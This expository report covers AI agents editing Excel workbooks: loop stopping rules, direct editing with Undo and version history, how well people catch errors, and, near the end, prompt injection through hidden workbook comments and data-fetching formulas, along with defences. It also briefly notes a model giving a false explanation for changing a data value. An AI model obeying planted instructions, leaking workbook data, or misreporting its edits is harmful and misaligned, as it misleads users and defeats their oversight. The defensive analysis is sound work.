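Every loop needs a rule for when to stop, usually a fixed limit on the number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticises this limit because it doesn't depend on what the model has written. The loop continues after an easy job is finished and may end before a hard one is. The paper proposes stopping based on how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next. That would save money on the North total, but the loop would stop once the total was stable, whether at 650 or 570.

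In spreadsheet work, a low limit on test-and-revise cycles seems to be enough. He et al. got better results with two cycles than with one, but a third or fourth didn't help further and sometimes made the work slightly worse, because the system made unhelpful edits. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a similar limit in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst whose checking loop runs at most twice. After Claude edits a workbook, LibreOffice recalculates it and a small model compares the values with the request. If they don't match, Claude makes a targeted fix and the small model checks again.

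Of 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks, 26 went into a second round, and 22 of those passed. Dastidar credits the loop with only six of those passes, so many of the other 16 were probably right already.

Diminishing returns also occur outside spreadsheets. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), three models improved their work by less in each round, while the cost rose roughly in line with the number of rounds. Stopping at a chosen threshold worked better than running a fixed number of rounds. Another round can also replace good work with bad if the checker makes mistakes. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) therefore includes a fallback that keeps the best version so far when it's unclear whether the checker is reliable enough.

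Agents that decide for themselves when to stop often work too long. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, recorded programming agents and tested the code at each step. After its own tests first passed, one model ran 18 more commands on average. In those runs, the extra work made up 42% of the cost in one agent program and 66% in another. In the cheaper program, the model usually submitted the code it already had.

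Yang and colleagues then tried stopping the agent once the same version of the code had passed twice. This cut costs by 23%, but the agent solved about one percentage point fewer problems, and the study was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points. The best stopping rule also depends on the agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke working code more often than they fixed faulty code, so stopping early improved the results.

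Checking can be cheap. Dastidar estimates that each call to Leni's small checker costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a leading model, though he hasn't published how much time the loop adds. The wait may matter more to users than the price. In *Finch*, ChatGPT took an average of 13 minutes on the simplest jobs and nearly 19 on those with three parts, and the longest run lasted about an hour and failed.

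Singh says none of the customers Microsoft first spoke to would wait longer than a minute. Then Shortcut released an agent that could take 25 minutes on a single request, and within a week people were happy to start a job and leave. They still wanted the agent to show its calculations on the sheet so they could inspect them afterwards. But someone who has left can't watch the changes appear or press Stop, so if 650 passes the model's own tests, nobody else will question it until the user comes back.

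## The case for applying changes at once and keeping them reversible

When an AI applies its changes at once, a user who starts a job and leaves will come back to find them in the workbook. Supporters think this approach suits most spreadsheet work, even when the user stays to watch. They argue that approving every step takes more attention than it saves, that people can judge a result better in the workbook than in a proposal, and that Excel can undo most edits.

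At ten seconds per cell, a user would need more than an hour and a half to approve the changes in an average *SpreadsheetBench 2* task one by one. A product could ask about a whole block of copied formulas at once, but even 30 prompts would keep the user at the desk for a job they had hoped to hand over. Nobody seems to have measured whether such prompts prevent enough mistakes to justify the time.

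Judging a result in place helps most when a change affects other cells. In the North sales example, a proposal to put the correct formula in F3 might show only the formula and its result, 570. Once the formula is on the sheet, the user can also see that next year's target in F4 has risen from 550 to 627. Charts and layouts are even harder to judge from a description.

Software companies give the most support to the claim about undoing edits. Wu (2025), in *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*, imagines finance professionals accepting formula suggestions "without hesitation" because they could instantly reverse any of them with Ctrl+Z.

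### Why Microsoft made editing the default

Older versions of Copilot mostly explained what to do. Carlos Otero of Microsoft's Excel team says in a livestream, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Excel Copilot Agent Mode*, that most chat requests in Excel were about editing the grid. People appreciated the explanations, but they still had to make the edits themselves.

In April 2026, Microsoft said that the "Allow editing" setting was on by default for many Copilot users. *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) reports that over the previous month, Excel users tried Copilot 67% more often per week, the share of responses with a thumbs up rose by 65%, and retention of new users rose by 50%.

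These figures suggest that people like having the work done for them. They don't show that the work was right, because a user who believes the 420 in F2 may well give the result a thumbs up. More tries per week could also include repeat attempts after a bad result. Microsoft gives no starting levels. It also credits better models for making direct editing possible, so some of the gain may come from the models.

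The same announcement calls user control "non-negotiable" and promises to make changes easier to preview and understand. Microsoft therefore still expects users to check direct edits, but to do much of the checking afterwards, and it has added several tools to help them.

### Finding out what changed

Copilot highlights its changes on the grid and marks each modified sheet with a green tab, but Microsoft says these marks clear once the Copilot turn is over. Someone who was away while Copilot worked may return to find no marks showing what it changed.

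Since November 2026, Copilot's reply has also included links to the new sheets, tables, ranges and charts. Before that, according to Microsoft, users had to read where the change was and find it themselves. The links are useful in a workbook with a dozen sheets, but they are in the chat, so a colleague who opens the file later won't see them.

That colleague can use Show Changes, a pane that lists recent edits. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* says the pane shows who made each edit, what they changed, where and when, along with the cell's previous value. The record goes back up to 365 days. Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026) announced a Copilot icon in Excel for the web that marks edits a person made with Copilot. If Copilot overwrote the sales target, the colleague could trace the 627 in F4 to an AI edit in F3 and see that F3 used to hold 500.

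The record has gaps, though. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says that Show Changes leaves out changes to charts, PivotTables and formatting, as well as hidden cells and filters. Previous values can be missing when the edit came from VBA or an add-in. This is serious for the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins, because the missing value could be the 500 the user needs to restore. Some actions, such as saving a copy of the file or editing it in an old version of Excel, also empty the pane.

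A user who doesn't want to read the list can ask Copilot about it. Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026) introduces a change-history skill that summarises recent edits, explains who or what made them, and can help undo particular ones. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* includes the suggested question "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?" The skill can report only the edits that Excel recorded, so it has the same gaps as Show Changes. A model writes the answer, and a user who doubts it has to check it against the Show Changes pane.

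Anthropic says Claude's add-in highlights every cell it updates and adds comments to explain the changes. Users can also turn on a log, which Claude keeps on a separate sheet called "Claude Log". The log stays with the workbook, so a colleague can read it without access to the chat. But Claude writes the log itself, so it is a weaker record than one Excel makes automatically.

All these aids show where something changed better than they show whether the change is right. A mark on F3 is informative because the user didn't expect a change there. But they asked for a new number in F2, so a mark on that cell adds very little, since the highlight looks the same whether the number is 570, 420 or 650.

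### What Undo can reverse

Excel's Undo reverses recent actions one at a time, starting with the newest. A user who notices an agent's mistake after making ten edits of their own therefore has to undo those ten first.

Until 2025, any edit by another company's add-in cleared the user's entire undo history. In September 2025, Wu announced that Undo now works for most of these edits. Developers can also group several edits so that a single Undo reverses them all, but a group times out after 20 seconds by default and 120 at most. An agent that edits a workbook for ten minutes will therefore probably leave the user several steps to undo.

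Some actions still can't be undone. Microsoft's list of such actions for add-ins includes deleting or copying a sheet, saving the workbook, and refreshing data from other sources. Any of these also clears earlier steps from the undo history. Suppose an add-in overwrites the target of 500 in F3, then deletes a spare sheet it had used for calculations. Losing the spare sheet hardly matters, and the deletion would look harmless to the user, but they can no longer use Undo to restore the 500. Copilot, which is part of Excel and not an add-in, may behave differently.

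The main fallback is version history, which restores an earlier copy of the whole workbook. It can bring back the 500 even when Undo can't, but restoring that copy also discards everything the user and their colleagues have done since. For a single lost number, it is safer to open the old version, read the number and retype it. After a large job that changed twelve sheets, the user may have to choose between losing an afternoon's work and repairing the damage by hand.

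Microsoft says version history works only for files in OneDrive or SharePoint, its cloud storage services. Its article *Collaborate with confidence with Show Changes in Excel web* gives the same requirement for Show Changes. Copilot's direct editing used to require cloud storage too, but Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* reports that it now works on files kept on the user's own computer. Those files have neither version history nor Show Changes. If Undo fails, the user can close the file without saving or go back to any copy they made.

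### After a macro or script has run

Undo is least useful for scripts, which can also do the most damage. Rubberduck VBA's *Undoing and Redoing Stuff* (2025) explains that Excel clears the undo stack when VBA code changes a worksheet, so the user can't undo the macro's changes or whatever they did just before running it. VBA has its own Undo command, but Microsoft's *Application.Undo method (Excel)* says it can't reverse what a macro has done.

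*Preserving the Undo List* describes a partial solution to this problem, in which a programmer writes a second macro that reverses the first and adds it to Excel's Undo list. The user can then undo the macro, but not their own earlier actions. A model could also write the second macro, but then somebody would have to check both.

| What happened | Can Undo reverse it? | Other ways back |
|---|---|---|
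| An add-in edited some cells | Usually | Version history |
| An add-in deleted a sheet | No, and earlier steps are lost | Version history |
| A VBA macro changed the sheet | No, unless its author wrote an undo macro | Version history |
| An Office Script changed the sheet | No | Version history |
| A script sent an email | No | None in Excel |

In every row that mentions version history, the file has to be in the cloud. Claude's add-in avoids the two script problems because it doesn't support macros or VBA, but a user can still ask a chatbot for a macro and paste it into Excel.

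### Changes that have already spread

Even a perfect Undo would restore only the workbook. Suppose F2 shows 420 at nine o'clock, a colleague's workbook reads that number at ten, and the user corrects it to 570 at eleven. The colleague's workbook will show 420 until it refreshes. A copy pasted into a report will stay wrong until someone replaces it, and by then a manager may have acted on it.

Shared files make this more likely, because colleagues can see Copilot's changes as soon as Excel saves them. Microsoft advises care with sensitive or shared files and reminds users they can undo changes or view earlier versions. But restoring the file doesn't help a colleague who has already used the figure.

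Scripts can also act directly outside the workbook. A VBA macro can send emails, and an automated job can run an Office Script overnight and pass the result to another system. Correcting the spreadsheet afterwards may achieve little, just as it would not have brought back Crypto.com's mistaken refund.

Users seem to make a similar distinction. Excel users came to accept long jobs that run without them. In Microsoft's interview, however, Singh says Outlook users love getting a list of proposed actions, such as sending a draft or deleting seven emails, and accepting or rejecting each one. Singh doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that nobody can reliably take back a sent email, while a cell is easy to change again.

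The case for applying changes at once is strong for ordinary cell edits in a file that one person is working on, especially if the file is in the cloud and that person checks it soon afterwards. The case weakens with every additional person or system that reads the file, and it fails for scripts that send messages or move money. A product could apply the safer edits immediately and ask before making other changes, but it would have to identify which cells other people depend on, and Excel can't track every report that somebody has copied a number into.

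### The COPILOT() function

In August 2025, Microsoft began testing the COPILOT function, which went further than direct editing by putting a model's answer straight into a cell. For example, `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)` sent 99 customer comments to an AI model and filled cells with its labels. Microsoft built the function into Excel's calculation engine, so the results updated automatically when the data changed. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reported that users could also put it inside ordinary functions such as IF. The model's answer could then determine what another formula showed.

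A SUMIFS formula written by a model gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, so checking it once is useful. The COPILOT function, by contrast, called the model again when the cell recalculated, and Microsoft warned that the answer might differ. It also warned that results could change as it replaced the underlying model, even if the user's inputs stayed the same.

Undo was little help with this, because when an answer changed during recalculation, nobody had edited that cell and there was nothing to reverse. Undoing the data change that had triggered the recalculation would run the function again, which might return a third answer. Microsoft suggested converting results to fixed values if they needed to stay the same.

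Microsoft also told people to use ordinary formulas for any task "requiring accuracy or reproducibility", and to avoid the function for financial reporting and other high-stakes work. It recommended the function for jobs such as summarising feedback or generating sample data.

Office Watch's *Excel's Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* tested `=COPILOT("sum the numbers above")`, which had been circulating on social media, and got a wrong total of 15. Adding the word "all" to the request produced a very different answer. Office Watch couldn't work out where the 15 came from, but Microsoft's help page offers a likely explanation. The function had access only to cells named in the formula, and this formula named none, so the model had no numbers to add. It still returned a number, with no warning that the total was wrong.

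Excel's COPILOT function never left testing. In August 2026, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the function on 14 September. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) explains that the change "helps streamline the Copilot experience within Excel", where the side pane offers many of the same abilities. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* criticises this explanation for lacking detail. The notice doesn't mention accuracy, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that Microsoft acted because of wrong answers.

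According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, old workbooks keep the answers the function already produced, but a cell that recalculates now shows #NAME?. The error is at least visible, but it can still do damage because one formula could fill a whole block of cells, and other formulas may depend on those cells.

Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) argues that the side pane is no replacement for the function, since a formula stays in the workbook, updates when its inputs change, and is visible to anyone who opens the file. The complaint is fair, but the side pane has one advantage for checking. If a user asks it to label the same 99 comments in a new column, the labels they check today will still be there tomorrow. However, when a hundredth comment arrives, it will have no label until somebody asks Copilot again.

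## Do people find the errors when they review?

Approving a change beforehand and undoing it afterwards both depend on someone noticing that the change is wrong. People who deliberately look for errors in a spreadsheet find roughly six in ten, but people who are clicking through prompts while trying to do something else seem to find far fewer.

Users miss errors for different reasons. Some never look, some look but can't tell a right formula from a wrong one, and a few have doubts but then accept a fluent explanation. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, showing fewer approval prompts could help a user who has stopped reading them, but not one who doesn't understand SUMIFS.

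### Hunting for planted errors

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Each student first inspected it alone, and Panko took care to stop them from rushing. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three.

Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight. The groups found 83%. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the students took about 45 minutes to review a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas, or more than two minutes per formula.

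The groups never found an error that all three members had missed on their own, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Pooling the members' individual findings without a meeting may therefore be enough. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) took people who had corrected spreadsheets alone and calculated what every possible group of three would have corrected between them. The average was 81% of the errors, almost the same as for Panko's groups.

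Extra reviewers still add less than individual detection rates would suggest. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95% and miss 5%. Panko's groups missed 17%, probably because some errors are hard for everybody to find. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that almost all the gain from teams came from the kinds of error that individuals find hardest, but the teams clearly missed some of those too.

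*Sarbanes-Oxley* notes that Panko's students found fewer of the errors in long formulas, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites research on human error in which people had difficulty recognising that something was missing. The errors in the North sales example are omissions. The formula that returns 420 leaves out two rows and the one that returns 650 leaves out a condition, but everything that is in those formulas looks sensible.

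*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* also describes a 1993 experiment in which people working alone found 56% of the errors, the same share that Aurigemma and Panko's students found later. Accountants did slightly better than MBA students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

A 60% catch rate is much less useful for a big workbook, where one missed error can spoil the result, than for a job that contains only one error. An inspector with a 63% chance of finding each of eight errors would find all eight only about once in 40 attempts. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) puts the maximum catch rate at about 80%, even for groups that check every cell, and calls the process "exhausting and expensive".

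Ordinary reviewers may do worse than these students, who had plenty of time and knew their task. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) uses records of commercial software inspections to estimate that a person checking code alone would catch only 20% to 40% of the errors. It adds that inspectors who work faster catch fewer.

### When analysts check AI-written code

People wrote the spreadsheets in those experiments. The most useful numbers on AI output come from *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024). The study's 18 participants regularly analysed data and could write Python. Each used an AI tool to answer six questions, such as which Nivea products had the highest ratings.

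The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI always got them wrong at first. Each task contained two traps. In the Nivea task, the AI overlooked the company's sub-brands and failed to clean up the column of ratings. Participants knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes, and they told the experimenter when they believed the result was right.

In 31 of 108 attempts, they said so while a mistake remained. The experimenter then gave them a hint, which an office worker with a wrong formula would not get. With that help, they solved all but seven of the tasks within 15 minutes.

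These skilled analysts expected mistakes and looked for them, but still accepted a wrong answer 29% of the time. The people who tried ColDeco did even worse on its faulty programs. The 29% is not directly comparable with Panko's 63%, because the analysts could keep questioning the AI and revising the result.

### Approving without looking

The clearest evidence that people stop checking comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its confirmation prompts. That figure by itself is weak evidence, since most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. It also leaves out the prompts that people have switched off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

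Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Users refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls users' loss of attention to prompts "approval fatigue". Fatigue could explain the drop, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

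There are two reasons to be careful with the 13.6%. Anthropic published it to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on somebody else's files and had little to lose. However, lack of skill probably explains few of the misses, because the command was plainly dangerous and most people who read it should have recognised the problem.

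Users seem to take plans more seriously than individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the actions. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind or matters of taste, and plans may be wrong more often than actions. But if people do read plans more closely, that is a problem for spreadsheets, because they are giving their best attention to a document that can't show the 420.

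### Looking only where the software points

A person can also search part of a sheet carefully and ignore the rest. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues tested whether a checking tool encourages this. Their 2021 experiment used a real cost-estimate spreadsheet from the energy company Enron, with 50 formulas. The spreadsheet already contained one fault, and they planted eight more. They set up their tool, SmellChecker, to highlight only four of the nine faults.

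The 59 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One group had no tool, another had SmellChecker, and a third had SmellChecker with prominent warnings that it didn't detect every kind of fault.

| Average per person | No tool | Tool | Tool with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 9 | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| Correct formulas marked as faulty | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
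| Minutes spent | 11.28 | 6.39 | 10.85 |

People who had the tool but no prominent warning found fewer faults than people who had no tool. Almost everyone in the first group stopped after finding the four highlighted faults. They were very confident that the tool had helped them find everything, but on average they had missed more than half of the faults. They also rated the task as easier than the other groups did.

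The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the researchers designed the tool to miss five of the nine faults. A tool that highlighted eight could have helped a great deal. Mukhtar and colleagues also used only one spreadsheet, and its highlighted faults were slightly easier to find. But the habit they observed is easy to imagine in Excel, where Copilot highlights the cells it has changed and users would naturally take the highlights as a guide to what needs checking. The order missing from the 420 is in row 8, which would not be highlighted because it has not changed.

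*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in many kinds of office and professional work about 936 occasions when they had used AI. They reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically where they had more confidence in themselves. A message that an agent has tested its own work might raise people's confidence in it and so lead them to review it less critically.

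This doesn't show that trust causes people to miss errors, because the participants were describing their own thinking, and someone who trusts AI with a routine job may be right to do so. Some participants said they didn't think critically because they didn't realise they needed to. Others were short of time, didn't see it as part of their job, or found it hard to improve an answer in a field they didn't know well. Better training might help with the last of these problems, but not with the shortage of time.

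### Looking without being able to judge

Code is the most complete record of what an AI has done with someone's data, but few people may be reading it. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations, in September and October 2025. Asked how they checked AI output, they mentioned these methods, among others:

| Way of checking | People who mentioned it, out of 18 |
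|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking some values | 5 |
| Checking summary figures, such as the lowest and highest values | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

These numbers are small and come from an open conversation, so participants may use methods they didn't mention. Most of the 18 said they didn't fully trust AI, but the most common check was to see whether anything looked wrong. That check won't find silent errors, such as the one a participant described in which code runs but groups the data incorrectly, with results that "look very fine at first glance".

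Some of these practitioners couldn't have read the code because they work in programs such as Excel and Tableau, a charting program, and don't write code themselves. Chatbots also often don't show the code behind a chart by default.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed how 22 people at a large software company checked an AI assistant's work with both the code and the data in front of them. Half of the participants mainly used spreadsheets for analysis. The researchers asked them to imagine that an intern had used the assistant and wasn't sure of the answer. Participants could read the assistant's explanation and its Python code, and could sort and filter the data at each stage.

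Gu and colleagues recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained errors, but they don't report how many errors people caught. In 41 of the checks, people started by working out what the AI had done, and many turned to the data only after something had made them suspicious.

Several participants lacked confidence in their verdicts because they couldn't fully follow the code. Two preferred to rely on the AI's written explanation. That is reasonable for someone who can't read Python, but it means checking the AI's work against the AI's own description of it. Others found workarounds. One person who had never used Python worked out how to do the job in SQL, a database query language, and compared the steps.

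Knowing the subject was sometimes enough to find an error. One participant noticed that a list of the Bollywood films with the best return on investment included *Jurassic World*, which isn't a Bollywood film. Nothing about the 420 is as obviously wrong.

### Doubts that an explanation settles

Skilled reviewers can also miss errors, as one of Gu and colleagues' tasks shows. The question was which city had the most incoming flights and how many each airline operated. The AI filtered the data in the wrong order and counted rows of bookings instead of flights.

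A software engineer who was very comfortable with code doubted the result at first, but compared the AI's explanation and code with the data and wrongly decided that it "looked more or less correct". A technology strategist who mainly used spreadsheets thought that 2,800 flights seemed like a lot for one day, investigated, and noticed a problem. Two people are too few to show that common sense beats programming skill, but the engineer's mistake is hard to explain as a failure to check the work or understand Python.

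Another participant was checking how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI had counted units, but the question was about different products. The participant went through the original data by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to decide what the answer should be, and then found that the AI's result matched. This check had the same weakness as the model's own test of the 650, because the participant adopted the AI's mistaken definition along with its method.

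An accurate explanation can still lead a reader to accept a wrong formula. "Adds up all sales in the North" accurately describes the formula that returns 650, but a reader who hasn't yet thought about refunds may take it as confirmation that the formula is right.

Other explanations may simply be false, like the one Opus gave for changing a data value in Grossman and Hsu's power-company problem.

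These cases are only anecdotes. To find out how often explanations mislead people, researchers would need to show the same wrong result to some people with an explanation and to others without one. Explanations may still do more good than harm. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, such as "assuming" that a column labelled 2021 held hotel rankings from that year. Stating an assumption gives readers something to disagree with, which a smooth account of the method mostly doesn't do.

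### What helped, and what it cost

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tried to build that idea into the software. Their participants used three versions of the tool. The conversational version answered the whole question at once, much like ChatGPT. The second worked step by step, showing its assumptions and code for each step so that the user could correct them before it continued. The third showed all its assumptions first, then a plan, then the code, and let the user edit each of them.

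People felt more in control with the three-phase and step-by-step versions than with the conversational version, and found them easier to check. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, it was tempting to "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Participants finished too soon 13 times with the conversational version, 10 times with the three-phase version and 8 times with the step-by-step version, but these differences weren't statistically significant. People never solved four of the tasks they did with the step-by-step version, the most of the three, compared with one for the conversational version.

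The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement, but the drop from 13 to 8 could still be real. Each version had only 36 attempts, and a study would need around 160 per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The table compares the measured effects of each change.

| Change | Effect on errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers instead of one, from Panko | Found 83% instead of 63% | At least three times the labour |
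| Prominent warnings about a tool's limits, from Mukhtar and colleagues | Found 6.26 faults instead of 4.05 | About 4.5 more minutes and three more false alarms per person |
| Step-by-step assumptions, from Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Finished too soon 8 times instead of 13, not significant | About 45 more seconds per task, not significant |
| Assumptions, then plan, then code, from Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Finished too soon 10 times instead of 13, not significant | About two more minutes per task, not significant |

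The warning seems the most efficient measure, at about two minutes for each extra fault found. But it mostly undid the harm the tool had caused, since people who had the tool and the warnings did not do significantly better than people with neither. The timing of the warning also mattered. The manual had told both groups that the tool could miss faults, which made no visible difference. The group that did better had to tick a box about the tool's limits before starting and saw another warning when they clicked to finish, and 57% of them then went back to the spreadsheet.

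The warning worked once, on people who had never seen it. Anthropic's results suggest it may become less effective as people see it repeatedly. Mukhtar and colleagues raise the same concern and leave open how often a tool should show such a warning.

The extra false alarms may be mostly a problem for beginners. Among people with more than a year of Excel experience, those who saw the warnings found 7.07 faults and wrongly marked 2.53 correct formulas on average. Similarly experienced people without the tool wrongly marked about as many, but these subgroups were small.

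Another option is to make people do some work before they accept an answer. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to wait for it or interact with it first. In a spreadsheet, the program could ask the user to estimate the North total before revealing it. Someone who guessed "about 600" would have a reason to question 420, but would accept a wrong total of 650 because it is close to the guess. Nearly everyone would also soon resent being asked for estimates.

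### From analysts to ordinary office workers

Panko studied students, Gu and colleagues studied staff at a software company, and Anthropic studied professional testers. The best evidence that the basic catch rate applies more widely comes from Mukhtar and colleagues. Their paid volunteers, more than a third of whom had used Excel for less than a year, found 62% of the faults without a tool. More than 20 years earlier, Panko's students had found 63%. Whatever their background, people asked to look for errors in a modest-sized spreadsheet probably find about six in ten.

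Office workers, however, are rarely asked to look for errors. They want the North total so they can finish a report. Most short requests also come out right, so a user who checks carefully will usually find nothing and has less reason to check the next time. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, by contrast, every first answer was wrong. Such experiments probably overstate how many errors people catch in daily work. The 13.6% from Anthropic's study may be closer for prompts that interrupt another task, but it can't be taken as the rate for formulas, because checking a command is different from checking a total.

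Other differences favour the office worker. A formula is usually much shorter than a Python script. Office workers also know their own data better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar spreadsheet, and they have to deal with the consequences of any errors they miss.

Above all, users know what they meant. The participants in these experiments checked answers to questions that somebody else had written, so the results provide little evidence about misread requests, where asking the user should help most.

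An experiment during ordinary work could settle much of this. Several hundred office staff would use an AI assistant for a month on jobs they already do, with copies of their own files. About nine in ten of its changes would be correct, and the rest would contain planted errors, including versions of the 420, the 650 and the overwritten target in F3. For misread requests, participants would first record privately what they meant, so that the researchers could tell a misreading from a reasonable answer.

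The researchers would randomly assign people to a plain confirmation prompt, a plan, a row-level view, or immediate changes with highlighting and Undo. If each person were given only one planted error, the study would need about 170 people in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 55%. Giving each person several errors would reduce that number, but too many would make participants suspicious. The study would also have to measure the time taken and count false alarms, since a user can catch every error by rejecting everything.

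The same experiment could separate the reasons people miss errors. Software logs would record whether each participant opened the formula or the rows behind it before accepting the change. Afterwards, a researcher could point to each formula with a missed error and ask whether it was right. Participants who now spot the fault had the skill to find it but hadn't looked closely enough, while those who still can't see it need a different kind of check. Hiding the AI's explanation from half the participants would show how many errors the explanation helps people find and how many it leads them to accept.

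## Who should decide when the file may contain hostile instructions?

Checking is harder when somebody has put text in the file to mislead the model. In a prompt injection attack, a file, web page or message contains instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. Microsoft (2025) explains that the software combines the user's request and the outside text into one input, and the model can mistake some of the outside text for a command.

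Hostile instructions in a workbook could be in a cell, a formula or a comment. PromptArmor, a security company, lists several ways they can get there, including supplier templates, text copied from websites, and services that turn incoming emails into spreadsheet rows. The user may not see them, for example because the text is white on a white background.

Suppose a distributor who earns a bonus on total sales sends the North orders in a workbook. A hidden comment in the workbook contains an instruction to count refunded orders. The user asks for paid orders only, but the model follows the comment and returns 650 instead of 570.

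The software can't ignore every instruction in a workbook, because many are legitimate. The model should follow a note such as "enter figures in thousands."

### When the formula is correct

The formula behind the 650 works as written, so it still passes most fixed checks. If the model writes tests, it may follow the distributor's comment there too. The user's own test or an independent total would show that the number is wrong.

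Even those checks fail if the attacker only wants the user's data. Suppose a sheet needs today's exchange rate, and hidden text leads the model to fetch it from the attacker's website. If the rate is right, every accuracy check passes, but the request could still send the attacker customer names from the workbook.

Excel sends the names as soon as it calculates the formula, so Undo and highlighting come too late. A person or a program has to stop the request before the formula takes effect.

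### Asking the user

Anthropic tells people to use Claude's Excel add-in only with trusted spreadsheets. Its examples of untrusted sources are downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports. In its own tests, Anthropic found unusual cases where an attacker could manipulate Claude into sharing sensitive information, changing financial records or deleting data.

The advice is sound but hard to follow. Someone comparing quotes from three suppliers has to open each supplier's file, and a trusted colleague's workbook may contain data from a website. Hidden text also makes it difficult to tell which files to trust.

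The add-in's second protection is a confirmation prompt for certain functions. Anthropic's support page lists them in groups, shown here with the reasons they are risky.

| Group | Examples | Why it is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching or importing outside data | WEBSERVICE, IMPORTDATA | The request can carry workbook data to an outside server, and the reply can contain more hidden instructions |
| Dynamic references | INDIRECT | The function turns text into a cell reference, so changing that text changes what the formula reads |
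| Command execution | DDE | It connects Excel to other programs and can start them |
| Code execution | CALL, EVALUATE | They can run code from outside the workbook or treat text as a formula |
| File access | FILES, FWRITE | They can list or change files elsewhere on the computer |
| System information | INFO, RTD | They can reveal details of the computer or connect to other software |

In October 2025, Anthropic listed only WEBSERVICE under external data fetching. By June 2026, it had added functions for share prices, translation and database queries. Such a list covers only the functions that someone thought to include. In its newer documentation, Anthropic drops the list and says only that users must confirm a "risky operation".

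An approval prompt works best when the action is unrelated to the task. A user who asked for the North total has good reason to refuse a formula that contacts a website. But if the task needs an exchange rate, a request to contact a website looks normal. The prompt shows the formula but not the hidden text that led the model to write it. Many people who rely on a model for formulas also won't know what DDE does.

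Users may also approve commands without reading them. When Anthropic showed testers a plainly dangerous command, most of them did so. PromptArmor has documented cases where security warnings and confirmation prompts did not stop data from leaving a workbook.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests a different kind of confirmation, in which the model's instructions specify when to pause for the user's approval. The models worked in realistic email, sales and project software, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. This confirmation policy cut the share of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% with GPT-6 Astra.

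Astra's data-leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The difference may be noise, but the policy clearly did little to prevent leaks. A model is unlikely to pause if it doesn't detect that it is about to leak something. These tasks tested how carefully the model worked more than how well it resisted hidden text, so the policy could do better or worse against an attacker.

### Letting the program or an administrator decide

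Microsoft divides defences into those that make an attack less likely to succeed and those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. Its Spotlighting technique is of the first kind. One version puts a special character between all the words of an outside document and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way, but the model may still follow them. A defence of the second kind is to block the software from contacting outside servers, so that it can't send them data even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

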